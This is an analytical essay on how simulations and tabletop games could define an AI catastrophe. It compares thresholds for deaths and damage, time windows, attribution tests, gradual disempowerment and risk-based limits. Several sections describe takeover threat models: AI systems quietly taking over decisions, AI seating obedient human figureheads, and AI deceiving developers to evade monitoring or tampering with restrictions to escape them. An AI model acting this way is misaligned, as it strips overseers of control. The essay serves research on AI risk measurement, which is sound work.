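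The choice of line can greatly change a model's results. Suppose that events a hundred times deadlier are ten times rarer, which is an invented assumption but a common kind of pattern for disasters. An event that kills 830 million people is then about 4,000 times rarer than one that kills 50. If 400 out of 1,000 runs contain an event above the legal line, only about one run in 10,000 should contain an event above the forecasting line. A researcher comparing policies might then find a high failure rate for all of them under the legal line and a rate of zero for all of them under the forecasting line, as under an extinction-only rule.

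None of these figures has a deep justification, and several changed during drafting. An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, and the final version lowered it to 50. New York's RAISE bill also used 100 people and covered harm "caused or enabled" by a model, the Kiowa County Press reported before the governor signed it. The governor later signed amendments that aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from 2023, referred only to the severe harm or death of "many individuals".

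Fixed sums of money also lose value over time. At 3% inflation, $1 billion in 2050 will buy about half of what it buys in 2026. Economic growth also makes a fixed sum smaller relative to the economy. Bostrom and Ćirković's $10 trillion was about a sixth of the world's annual output in 2008 and is less than a tenth now. In a model where AI makes the economy grow very fast, a fixed sum could become trivial within a few turns. SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions of frontier models and their developers, but not of its definition of catastrophic risk. A designer can avoid the problem by setting the threshold as a share of world output.

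The definitions also count different kinds of loss. The state laws count property damage and loss, and New York's excludes falls in the value of shares. The *Preparedness Framework* counts economic damage, which would normally include lost production. If an AI-driven market crash cut the total value of shares by $400 billion but caused no other damage, it would not reach New York's monetary threshold.

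### How fast the harm must happen, and whether it adds up

A time window can matter as much as the number of deaths. Suppose an AI-related disaster kills 1.2 billion people evenly over eight years. That is 150 million a year, or 750 million in any five years, which is less than 10% of the population, so it isn't a catastrophe under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. A disaster that killed 900 million people in two years would count, even though 300 million fewer died.

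The window is useful because more than 60 million people die in an ordinary year, so over a few decades the total passes 830 million without any disaster. The Institute's definition avoids this problem by counting only deaths from catastrophes and limiting the period. A designer who wants a longer window should count *excess* deaths, meaning those beyond what the model predicts without the disaster.

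Metaculus's question uses the change in total population, so births count too. Births normally exceed deaths by about 70 million a year. If 900 million extra people die in two years while births and ordinary deaths continue as usual, the population falls by 900 − 140 = 760 million, or about 9.2%. That falls short of Metaculus's threshold, although the same event passes the Institute's, because the extra deaths equal 10.8% of the population. Births would probably fall during such a disaster, so the result would depend on how the model handles births, which the designer may not have thought about.

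If the threshold is a tenth of the world's population, the year of the disaster matters too. The United Nations projects a population of about 9.7 billion in 2050, which would put the threshold at about 970 million deaths. A toll of 900 million would therefore count as a catastrophe in 2026 but not in 2050. This is sensible if the designer cares about what share of humanity survives, but hard to defend if each death matters equally.

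The state laws have no time window, but the harm must come from a single incident. If an AI system causes 60 separate accidents that each kill 50 people, none of them meets the threshold of more than 50 deaths, even though 3,000 people have died. A single incident can still cause harm for years. Someone who releases an engineered virus has arguably caused one incident, even if the last victim dies a decade later.

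A simulation needs a definition of "single incident" that a program can apply. If 10,000 copies of the same model each commit a small theft on the same day, the thefts might count as one incident because the copies share a flaw, or as 10,000 because the victims are different. The laws leave this choice to whoever applies them, so a designer could group events that share a cause and happen within, say, 30 days of one another.

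### What counts as AI causing the harm

A rule about AI catastrophes also needs an attribution test, which determines whether AI caused the harm. Existing definitions suggest several such tests.

**Direct cause** is the narrowest test. Summers and Coronado define a "killer AI" as a system that, by design or by circumstance, directly leads to physical harm or death. They include purely virtual systems as well as machines such as robots. But a chatbot that taught a terrorist to make a virus would probably fail the test, because a human made the decision and released the virus.

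**Material contribution** is the test in the three state laws. The model doesn't have to be the only cause or the last one. None of the acts defines the phrase in its list of terms, so a facilitator who borrows it has to decide how much help is material. The acts exclude information that was already publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the broad type of AI that includes frontier models. They also exclude harm that a frontier model caused together with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to it. In New York, a developer can still argue that another person, organisation or factor was responsible.

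Harm meets the **necessity** condition if it wouldn't have happened without AI. Lawyers call this the "but for" test. Anthropic's 2023 policy concerned devastation that an AI model directly caused and that wouldn't have occurred without it. The OECD's much broader definition of an AI incident includes harm that the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to "directly or indirectly".

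A researcher can apply the necessity test in a simulation by running the same world again without the AI, which a court can't do. Suppose a terrorist group tries to release a virus in each of 1,000 runs, with substantial help from an AI model, and succeeds in 100. The researcher repeats all the runs with the same random draws but without the model's help, and the attack still succeeds in 20 of those 100 runs.

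The number of AI catastrophes is zero under direct cause, because humans released the virus every time. It is 80 under necessity and arguably 100 under material contribution, since the model gave substantial help even in the 20 runs where the group would have succeeded without it. The failure rate is therefore 0%, 8% or 10%, although the model and the attacks are the same. The 8% figure is the most useful for judging a policy that restricts AI models, because it counts only the successful attacks that would have failed without the model's help.

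Necessity also has weaknesses as a test. If two rival AI systems each release a virus that would have killed everybody, neither was necessary, because the other would have killed everybody anyway. A designer can fix this by removing both systems and asking whether *AI* was necessary, but removing all AI from a world that has depended on it for twenty years changes almost everything, including who is in power and which wars happen. The designer therefore has to decide in advance what to remove. Removing a particular model or a particular act of assistance gives a much clearer comparison than removing AI as a whole.

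### A war, a pandemic and a power failure

The differences between these tests are easiest to see in cases where AI plays different roles.

Suppose two countries go to war because one of them is about to gain a decisive lead in AI. They use conventional missiles that humans aim and launch. AI doesn't directly kill anyone, and the state laws don't apply because no frontier model helped with a weapon, acted without oversight or evaded control. Yet the war would not have happened without AI, so it passes the necessity test. It might also satisfy the OECD's "directly or indirectly", if the development of AI led to the war. If it kills enough people, it counts in the forecasting questions that include deaths from any cause. It is unlikely to count in Metaculus's question about AI failure, because no AI system failed.

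A game could plausibly have to handle this case, since one AI exercise ended in a US nuclear strike on China. Even if AI systems had chosen the targets, the state laws would exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". That exclusion covers only the US government, so an identical strike by another country would have to pass the laws' other tests, including whether a human would have been committing murder, which is hard to apply to combat. A game designer who copies the legal definition could therefore treat the two sides of the same war differently.

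An AI-assisted pandemic fits the laws much better. If a frontier model gives expert-level help in creating a biological weapon and more than 50 people die, the event qualifies. It doesn't qualify if the model only repeated instructions anyone could have found in published papers. It may not qualify if a dangerous virus escaped by accident while researchers were using the model for legitimate vaccine work, because they weren't creating a weapon. The forecasting questions about total deaths treat the attack and the accident alike. An AI-specific question needs its own attribution test to distinguish both from a natural pandemic.

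The power failure is the most surprising case. Suppose an AI system that runs a national grid accidentally cuts the power in winter, and 3,000 people die of cold. The system directly caused the deaths, which are 60 times the legal threshold. But it didn't help with a weapon or evade anyone's control, and it didn't carry out a cyberattack or do anything that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. On a plain reading of the three acts, this isn't a catastrophic risk, however many people die. It would be one if the system had cut the power in a deliberate cyberattack without human oversight.

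The power failure wouldn't count as a catastrophe under either forecasting question, because 3,000 deaths are far too few. The *Preparedness Framework*'s definition of severe harm would probably cover it, since thousands of people died and the definition doesn't depend on what the AI was trying to do. The OECD's definition of an AI incident includes disruption of critical infrastructure. A designer interested in accidents should be careful with the state laws, because they mostly describe misuse and AI systems that act against people's wishes.

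### Four events under every definition

To compare the numbers, it helps to set the attribution problem aside. Suppose that a frontier model clearly causes each of these invented events and that the deadly ones involve conduct that the state laws cover:

- **Cyberattack:** AI agents act without human oversight and shut down several power grids. The attack kills 3,000 people and does $400 billion in damage, including many billions in damaged equipment.
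- **Slow pandemic:** a virus made with a model's expert help kills 50 million people over eight years.
- **Fast pandemic:** a similar virus kills 900 million people in two years.
- **Handover:** AI systems permanently take over all important decisions, as the pessimist fears in the invented game. Nobody dies and no property is lost.

| Definition | Cyberattack | Slow pandemic | Fast pandemic | Handover |
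|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic (2023) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| OECD, AI disaster | Probably | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling* | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
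| Forecasting Research Institute, catastrophe | No | No | Yes | No |
| Metaculus, catastrophe | No | No | Borderline | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute, extinction | No | No | No | No |

The definitions differ most on the cyberattack. It far exceeds the legal and company thresholds for both deaths and damage. Its 3,000 deaths are too few for Bostrom and Ćirković, but its $400 billion in damage falls between the $10 billion they excluded and the $10 trillion they included. Their definition therefore doesn't settle whether the attack counts as a catastrophe. That mattered little in a book about the whole subject, but it would be a problem for a computer program.

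The slow pandemic kills 50 million people, about as many as the 1918 influenza pandemic by a common estimate. Neither forecasting question would count it even if they all died within a week, because they would be only 0.6% of the world's population. A designer who uses a 10% threshold should be comfortable with a results table that shows no catastrophe after a disaster of that size.

The fast pandemic counts as a catastrophe under almost every definition except extinction, though whether it meets Metaculus's definition depends on births. But the state laws and the two OpenAI frameworks put it in the same category as the cyberattack, which killed 300,000 times fewer people. If one policy prevents every fast pandemic and another prevents the same number of cyberattacks, a model that counts only how many runs cross those thresholds will score the two policies equally. Recording the number of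 deaths in each run, as well as whether it crossed the threshold, lets the model distinguish between them.

No definition clearly counts the handover as a catastrophe, but several are worded loosely enough that they might. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling* includes severe disruption of the global social and political order, and treats gradual loss of control as one of its catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists loss of control as a category of risk, but doesn't specify whether losing control without casualties is severe enough. The state laws mention evading control, but count it as a catastrophic risk only if casualties or property losses follow. The handover might qualify as theft if the AI systems had seized more than $1 billion in property, but in the invented game people gave control away.

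The same laws might still require a developer to report part of the handover. An AI deceiving its developer to evade monitoring can be a critical safety incident even without casualties, provided that it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. An open and voluntary transfer of power would involve no such deception. Lowering the death threshold from 830 million to 50, or even to one, would not cover a handover in which nobody dies. A designer who thinks the players in the invented game have lost needs permanent disempowerment as a separate endpoint.

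## Why the line is hard to fix in advance

Once a designer adds permanent disempowerment to the rule, someone has to decide when it has happened. This is harder to date than a death because people in the invented game give up control gradually, over ten turns.

A threshold set before play can trigger too late, after the players have lost every chance to change the result. It can also fail to trigger when a catastrophe has happened, or trigger when none has happened. Lowering the threshold usually makes late and missed triggers less common but false ones more common. Some kinds of change are hard to catch wherever the designer sets the threshold.

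### Slow change with no decisive step

People often picture an AI catastrophe as a single event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative one. In the accumulative version, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until even a modest event can cause an irreversible collapse.

Her illustration is set in 2040. Fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, and networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and mass surveillance has made people afraid to speak freely. Society might survive any one of these, but together they leave it with little capacity to absorb another shock.

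A rule that requires mass deaths would not trigger for years, until the collapse, when it is too late to do anything. Even then, the collapse might not be attributed to AI. The final shock could be an ordinary bank failure that AI didn't directly cause. The necessity test can also fail, as it does with two rival viruses, because removing any one of the disruptions may leave enough others to cause the collapse.

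*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a path to catastrophe without a collapse. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. Workers receive about 60% of US national output, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems do the work, generate tax revenue through their profits and staff the security forces, institutions lose much of their reason to look after people. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens.

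Losses in one area also make losses elsewhere more likely. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend the money lobbying against rules that protect workers. If the state responds by paying everyone an income, people become dependent on a state that no longer needs them. None of this requires an AI system to seek power, and each step can make sense to whoever takes it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly describes loss of control as the sum of many local, often rational decisions to delegate.

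A designer who expects a sudden loss might decide that a run fails if the AI share of key decisions rises by more than 10 percentage points in one turn. But a share that starts at 10% and rises by 8 points a turn reaches 90% after ten turns without triggering this rule. A limit on the share itself would detect the slow rise, but the date of the catastrophe would then depend on a number for which the designer has little evidence. In this example, the run fails in turn four if the limit is 40%, in turn six if it is 50%, and in turn eight if it is 70%, even though the share rises by the same amount every turn. Kulveit and colleagues list the location of the tipping points among the open questions for researchers.

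Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, adds interactions between harms. His model makes three claims: AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm, the combination will be much worse than the sum of its parts, and the result will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. The second claim rests mainly on the idea that some harms weaken a society's ability to deal with others. He gives four ways this could happen:

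- Unemployment and inequality lead to unrest, which weakens the state.
- Repeated emergencies use up money, staff and public patience, as Covid did in British hospitals.
- Rich people can protect themselves from many of the harms, so those with the most power have less reason to act.
- Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problem is.

A model that treats each hazard separately can miss a catastrophe even when its outcome threshold is reasonable, because one hazard can make another deadlier. If an attack on hospital computers would kill 100,000 people by itself and an engineered virus would kill 600,000, adding the two gives 700,000 deaths, which is below a threshold of a million. But if the virus arrives while the hospitals are out of action, the true figure might be 1.5 million.

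Bales claims only that this kind of catastrophe is plausible enough to deserve study. He chooses to focus on how things could go badly, but acknowledges that harms can offset one another. For example, a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents something worse.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight back, so trends may branch, stop or reverse. His central criticism is that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes the risks worse, and describe societies that slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. If he is right, a limit of 50% on AI's share of decisions could easily give a false trigger. For example, the facilitator might stop the game in turn six when voters would have elected governments to take control back in turn seven.

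His criticism is fair if it is about emphasis, but both scenarios do consider resistance. Kasirzadeh describes citizens who resist surveillance and get more of it as a result, and her sketch of the accumulative path includes temporary recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate. They answer that strikes lose their force when employers don't need workers, and protests lose theirs when an automated security service can predict and prevent them. People may well resist, so the disagreement is partly about whether they would start while they still have something to withhold.

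### Outcomes settled before anyone is hurt

In a variant of the invented game, both governments replace their last human soldiers in turn four and close the academies that trained officers. Everyone is still safe and prosperous. In turn nine, the AI systems divert farmland and electricity to their own uses, and people begin to starve. A threshold based on deaths is crossed in turn nine, but the players could not have changed the outcome after turn four.

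Bostrom wrote in 2002 that human potential and values might erode over a long time, even though choices made much earlier had already determined the outcome. Kulveit and colleagues quote this passage.

This delay can distort a comparison of policies. Suppose a researcher runs a model 1,000 times, with each run covering 2026 to 2050. Humans permanently lose control in 250 of the runs, 10 for each year, and the resulting deaths come ten years later. By 2050, deaths have occurred only in the 150 runs where humans lost control by 2040, so a harm threshold gives a failure rate of 15% when the true rate is 25%.

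Suppose a policy doesn't prevent any of these losses but extends the delay from ten years to twenty. Only runs that lost control by 2030 record deaths before the model stops, so the failure rate falls to 5%. The policy seems to have prevented two-thirds of the catastrophes, but it only delayed them. The delay might still be valuable because people live longer, but the researcher would be wrong to report it as prevention.

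The rule could trigger when control is lost instead of when people die, but the loss also has to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* excludes dependence, temporary delegation and interruptions that end. In the game, the designer would need a reason to think that the governments couldn't reopen their academies in turn five.

In a computer model, a researcher can estimate when the outcome was settled by saving the state of the world at every turn and restarting the run from each one with different policies. If 30 of 100 restarts from the beginning of turn four avoid the bad ending, but none of the 100 restarts from the beginning of turn five do, the outcome was probably settled in turn four. This method takes a lot of computing and covers only the policies that somebody thought to try. It is seldom practical in tabletop games, because people would have to replay each turn many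 times.

### Changes that are hard to measure

A rule about control also needs a way to measure control. Kulveit and colleagues point out that many social systems have no external reference point for how well they serve human interests. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* attributes part of the difficulty to humanity's lack of a central authority and agreed goals. A company has managers and stated objectives, so an observer can at least ask whether the managers are getting what they want. Humanity's direction comes from billions of people interacting through markets, institutions and culture, so no single person or office losing control would establish that humanity had lost it.

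The ordinary signs of a healthy society can also be misleading. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people keep or even increase their wealth while their share of economic influence shrinks. Output grows and crime falls. Elections continue, but politicians depend on AI systems to draft, interpret and implement laws. A scoring system based on income, safety and the existence of elections would rate this society highly.

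Suppose a minister accepts every recommendation an AI system makes for five years. She may understand the recommendations and be willing to reject a bad one, or she may have lost the ability to judge them after the first year. In both cases, the records show 100% human approval and no disputes. Kulveit and colleagues name this as a basic research problem, since researchers need to distinguish AI that helps people make decisions from AI that displaces them.

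Armed forces have the same problem, with more at stake. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small decreases in human control might go unnoticed until people have already ceded authority. It suggests that tracking the same measurements over time might reveal the trend earlier, but also calls for a formal definition of disempowerment, without which it isn't clear what to measure.

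A backup that nobody uses is especially hard to assess. A government may have a manual override for its power grid, and a facilitator could record that humans are able to take control. But if the last trained operator retired eight years ago, nobody can use the override. A drill would reveal this, but cutting off real electricity is disruptive, and it becomes more dangerous the longer the grid has depended on AI.

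A simulation has an advantage here because its author can store both a true value and the value officials believe, such as the chance that the override works. The rule can use the true value while the simulated governments act on the believed one. Counting the runs in which those governments respond too late gives an estimate of how much harm the poor measurement causes. But the estimate is only as accurate as the author's guess about the gap between the two values.

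### Sudden jumps

When change is slow, a designer has too many possible places to draw the line. With a sudden jump, several lines work equally well, but they all trigger at the moment of disaster.

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models this with a control parameter *α*, which varies at random, and a critical value *α*<sub>c</sub>. The state of the AI system, *x*, might measure how far its behaviour has departed from what people intended. Below the critical value, the system stays close to a safe state. Above it, the safe state disappears and the system jumps to a distant one. The loss *Y* is

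*Y* = 0 if *α* < *α*<sub>c</sub>, and *Y* = *g*(*x*) if *α* ≥ *α*<sub>c</sub>

where *g* converts the new state into an amount of harm.

Suppose *α* measures society's dependence on AI, rises from 90 by one point a turn, and has a critical value of 96. There is no harm for five turns, then 300 million people die in turn six. Outcome thresholds of one million and 100 million deaths would both trigger in that turn, so the choice between them hardly matters. Neither gives the players any warning, and players who judged the risk by past harm would have been reassured until turn six.

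Perrier's main theorem makes the stronger claim that the probability of a very large loss is essentially the probability of crossing the critical value. If so, keeping *α* safely below *α*<sub>c</sub> would also limit the chance of extreme harm, and one would only need to estimate the chance of crossing. The second conclusion doesn't follow from the examples. The proof assumes that *x* becomes infinite as *α* falls to *α*<sub>c</sub> from above, but in the paper's working example *x* is proportional to the square root of *α* − *α*<sub>c</sub>, which is zero at that point. A small crossing then causes a small loss. If harm is proportional to *x*, a loss ten times as large requires *α* to exceed *α*<sub>c</sub> by a hundred times as much.

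The theorem still fails if the formula does become infinite at the critical value. The loss is then largest just above the line and shrinks further away, so a gigantic loss requires *α* to land in a very narrow band, which is much less likely than crossing the line. The two probabilities match in the simpler case where any crossing causes at least some large, fixed loss, as in the example with 300 million deaths. A designer can therefore use the idea of a jump, but shouldn't treat the chance of crossing as the chance of an extreme disaster without saying how much harm results when *α* only just crosses the line.

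To warn players, the rule has to track *α* instead of deaths, so its designer must know what *α* is and what its critical value is. Perrier doesn't settle what *α* is, but suggests computing power, the degree to which a system acts as an independent agent, or the intensity of attacks on its safeguards. Nobody has measured a critical value for any of these. If the true value is 96, a limit of 80 may end many games that were in no danger, and a limit of 110 takes effect too late. The modeler chooses the critical value, so it makes sense to repeat the analysis with several values and see whether the preferred policy changes.

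### What a simple model may leave out

All these difficulties arise even in a model that contains the process leading to disaster. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) question whether a simple model can contain it. They examine the hypothesis that virtually any goal, if an AI pursued it to the extreme, would result in human extinction. Without taking a position on whether the hypothesis is true, they ask what a model would have to include to be useful for evaluating one common argument for it.

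In their analogy, Alice has pointed her rocket at the Moon, and Bob argues that it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model can't test Bob's argument unless it includes the Moon's motion, however precise it is in other respects, and a crude model that includes this motion might be enough.

The argument about AI is that people will describe their goals imperfectly, that an AI pursuing such a goal has reason to take apart its surroundings for resources, that humans depend on those surroundings, and that a powerful enough AI will get round any restrictions. From this, Kovarik and colleagues derive conditions for an informative model:

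- Ideas that matter to people, such as "harm", cannot be basic elements of the model. An AI that chooses between two buttons marked "help" and "harm" never faces the problem of working out what harm is.
- The AI must be able to change or dismantle almost anything in its world.
- Some outcome must represent human extinction.
- The AI must have at least one realistic way round its restrictions. It might work through other agents, copy itself, tamper with the restrictions or exploit something its designer didn't know about.
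- The model's author must have tried to represent the real phenomenon with reasonable accuracy.

Each condition makes a model more complicated. A rigorous proof requires experts to work out the AI's best strategies, which soon becomes impossible as complexity grows. The alternative is to experiment with increasingly powerful AI, which could cause the disaster under study. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods might not be able to show whether AI could cause extinction.

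The first condition conflicts with a program's need for state variables and cut-offs. A rule such as "human control is below 0.2" makes control a basic element of the model, like the button marked "harm". A real AI system might put an obedient human in every senior post, and a count of human decision-makers would still come to 100%. The simulated AI can do this only if the model's author thought of it and included the difference between humans who make decisions and humans who only sign them.

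Some simple models are still useful. Kovarik and colleagues consider only AI agents with goals their designers didn't intend, and they assume unlimited power to optimise, which may not be achievable. Their conditions are for testing whether an argument that AI would cause extinction is sound. A researcher who assumes a 2% annual chance of an AI-caused famine and asks how many lives food stocks would save isn't testing that argument, so their model doesn't need to meet the conditions.

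They also accept that researchers may learn something by splitting the problem into parts and studying each one. For example, one model might test only whether an AI can escape a particular restriction. A model too complex for proofs can still be useful for experiments. They expect gradual disempowerment to be just as hard to study formally, but they don't carry out a similar analysis of it.

Tabletop exercises meet some of the conditions better than small computer models do. Human players can react flexibly, invent moves the designer never considered, and argue about whether an obedient figurehead counts as human control. But the facilitator has to decide whether an unforeseen move works, and may reject one that a more capable AI would find. The argument is most useful as a warning about low failure rates. If the AI in a model has three ways to escape and safeguards block all three, the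 failure rate of zero is no evidence about whether a fourth would work.

### Indicators, revisions and hold periods

When one measurement is unreliable, a model can use several. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national output, the fraction of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. They also suggest tracking the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can still understand the law. A rule can then require a certain number of these indicators to pass their limits.

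Suppose three indicators each flag 80% of the runs in which humans have lost control and 20% of the other runs, and their errors are independent. Humans lose control in 100 of 1,000 runs.

| The rule triggers when | Real losses caught, out of 100 | False triggers, out of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Any one indicator passes its limit | 99 | 439 |
| At least two pass | 90 | 94 |
| All three pass | 51 | 7 |

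Requiring two of the three indicators improves on using a single one, which would catch 80 losses and give 180 false triggers, but more than half of the runs it counts as catastrophes are still false triggers. The improvement also depends on the indicators making independent errors. That assumption is optimistic here, because rapid growth and good public services could mask a loss of influence in all three indicators at once. If the three always made the same mistakes, the second and third would add no information.

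Designers can also revise the line on a schedule. Kasirzadeh recommends basing critical thresholds for AI's social risks on risk assessments, past trends and a range of experts, then updating them regularly as technology and society change. Regular updates help replace obsolete limits, but they make it harder to compare runs from before and after each change. Researchers can apply a new rule to old runs only if they saved the state variables, not just a record of "catastrophe" or "no catastrophe".

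Revising the line is especially risky when change is slow, because the people who revise it get used to the change. For example, a panel might reset the limit every five years to 20 percentage points above AI's current share of decisions. If the share rises by 15 points between reviews, it never reaches the limit, even as it approaches 100%. The panel could prevent this by keeping the original limit alongside the new one and explaining any difference.

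A hold period addresses Jedlička's objection that trends reverse. If AI's share of decisions has to stay above 50% for three turns, one alarming turn followed by a successful backlash doesn't end the game. But the hold also delays the verdict, so a short game can end before a real loss counts. With ten turns and a three-turn hold, a loss that begins in turn nine or ten cannot count. If losses are equally likely to begin in any turn, the rule misses a fifth of them. The designer can continue the run for two more turns or record such endings as unresolved.

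Brief recoveries also make the line hard to fix. On a path like the one Kasirzadeh sketches, control might collapse for two turns, recover for one and collapse again, with each recovery weaker than the last. A rule that restarts its count of turns after every recovery would never trigger. Requiring the condition to hold in any four of six turns would detect this pattern, but it would also classify some societies that were slowly regaining control as catastrophes.

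## Ending a run on estimated risk instead of harm done

In the variant of the invented game where the governments replace their last human soldiers in turn four, a rule based on deaths ends the run in turn nine, long after the outcome was settled. A rule based on estimated risk might end it in turn four. A simple version is "the run fails once the estimated probability of human extinction passes 10%".

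Saying that a run "fails" when the estimated risk of catastrophe passes 10% could mean two things. The players may have lost, so the run ends and counts as a catastrophe, or their plan may have failed a safety check, so they must stop or change course while the run continues. Suppose that under policy A the estimate peaks at 12% in turn three, then falls to 1% because the players pause development and fix the problem. Under policy B it stays at 9% throughout. If passing 10% is a loss, A fails and B passes, even though A leaves humanity much safer. If it is a failed safety check, the check worked under A, since the players paused and fixed the problem.

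Other industries mostly use risk limits to prompt action. Koessler and colleagues describe the usual process, in which a company estimates the risk, adds safety measures if the risk exceeds the limit, and then estimates it again. Exceeding the limit can also oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, who may have a veto. A game could copy this with two limits. Above an estimated risk of 1%, the players might have to pay for an independent evaluation, and above 10%, nobody could train a stronger model until the estimate fell.

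An alarm also needs an estimate of the risk if current policies continue. Suppose a panel puts the chance of extinction at 20% if nobody changes course and 1% if governments pause AI development, which it thinks is 70% likely. The overall probability is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 20% = 6.7%, which is too low to trigger the alarm, partly because the panel expects governments to act as if it had sounded. Using the estimate for current policies gives 20% and avoids this circularity. The same ambiguity affects real forecasts. A commenter on Hanania's newsletter article *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* argues that some optimistic forecasts must already include the chance that governments will ban or curb the technology.

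### The case for risk thresholds, and the reasons for caution

Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds because they directly limit the likelihood and severity of harm, which is what society cares about. A capability threshold can restrict a model that is harmless in practice. Risk thresholds can also use one unit, such as expected deaths, for both cyberattacks and biological weapons. Without a common unit, a company may accept far more risk in one area than in the other without noticing.

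A company that has just trained an expensive model has a strong incentive to decide that the model's risks are acceptable. Publishing a risk limit beforehand makes that harder. The limit also ties the risk estimate to a decision, so the company can't easily commission an assessment and ignore it. Because the limit doesn't prescribe particular safeguards, companies can adopt better ones as they appear.

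The main reason for caution is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and researchers have a poor understanding of why AI systems fail. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about terrorists' intentions and society's weak points. Koessler and colleagues add that a strict limit may make the estimates worse, since a company whose model is slightly over the limit can choose assumptions that bring it under. They suggest having different people assess different steps of a scenario. For a biological attack, one person might estimate how much AI helps with the idea, another with acquiring the materials, and another with releasing the weapon.

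Two other difficulties would remain even with good estimates. AI has so many uses that a regulator must decide which consequences a developer should answer for. Someone must also decide how much risk is acceptable, which involves judgements about the value of a life and the interests of future generations. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model.

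Their advice is to use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds:

1. Decide how much risk of a stated harm is acceptable.
2. Build a risk model that traces the paths from a model's capabilities to that harm.
3. Find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit.
4. Require safeguards at that level that would keep the risk below the limit.

Companies would then rely mainly on capability tests, which are more dependable than risk estimates. They could also consult a risk estimate directly when deciding whether to release a model, as a check on outdated capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues don't want a risk estimate alone to settle either decision until the estimation methods improve.

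A game designer can do the same work before anyone plays. Suppose her limit is a 1% annual chance of a million deaths, and her risk model gives a 2% chance once an AI can guide a novice through every step of making a virus. During play, the facilitator only has to judge whether any AI has that ability, which is easier than estimating the odds of disaster. If one does, that should trigger safeguards instead of ending the run.

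### What AI developers' own documents say about risk

A designer who wants to use an AI developer's risk threshold will have trouble finding one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. No company stated its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability, and all twelve scored below 25% for defining it.

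Some companies defined only part of a risk threshold. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm but not an acceptable probability of it. xAI specified more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but gave no equivalent figure for loss of control. Google DeepMind declined to set risk criteria for misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its developers didn't intend, because it considered its capability levels for that risk exploratory. The scores cover only what the companies published, so a company might have stricter internal limits.

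The practice had changed little by the following spring. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers most often use capability thresholds instead of limits on likelihood and severity. It also finds that many increasingly rely on marginal risk, the difference a model makes compared with some baseline, but choose different baselines. In the version of Anthropic's framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed, the company said it might lower its required safeguards if a rival had already developed equally dangerous capabilities without them, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

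A game that limits only each developer's marginal risk can miss a large total risk. If each of five developers adds 3 percentage points to the probability of extinction, each stays below a 10-point limit on marginal risk, but together they add 15 points. A rule that declares the run lost should therefore use total risk, even if the rules for individual developers use marginal risk.

### Nuclear limits, and how engineers check them

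Nuclear regulators set numerical limits on risk. According to Koessler and colleagues, the British regulator treats the risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. A common approach for risks between two such limits is to keep reducing them until the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

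The Dutch nuclear industry has a limit that becomes much stricter for larger accidents. For an accident that kills 10 × *N* people, the acceptable probability per year is

10<sup>−5</sup> / *N*<sup>2</sup>

The limit is 1 in 100,000 for ten deaths, 1 in 10 million for a hundred, and 1 in a billion for a thousand. Each tenfold increase in deaths reduces the acceptable probability a hundredfold, so regulators treat one accident with a thousand deaths as worse than a hundred accidents with ten deaths each.

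A 10% chance of extinction is extremely high by these standards. Spread evenly over a decade, it comes to about 1% a year, so each person's risk of death is roughly 100 times the level that the British regulator calls unacceptable. Applied to the deaths of all 8.3 billion people, the Dutch formula would set a limit of about 1.5 × 10<sup>−23</sup> a year. The formula wasn't designed for extinction, and no estimate could be precise enough to show that an AI policy met such a limit.

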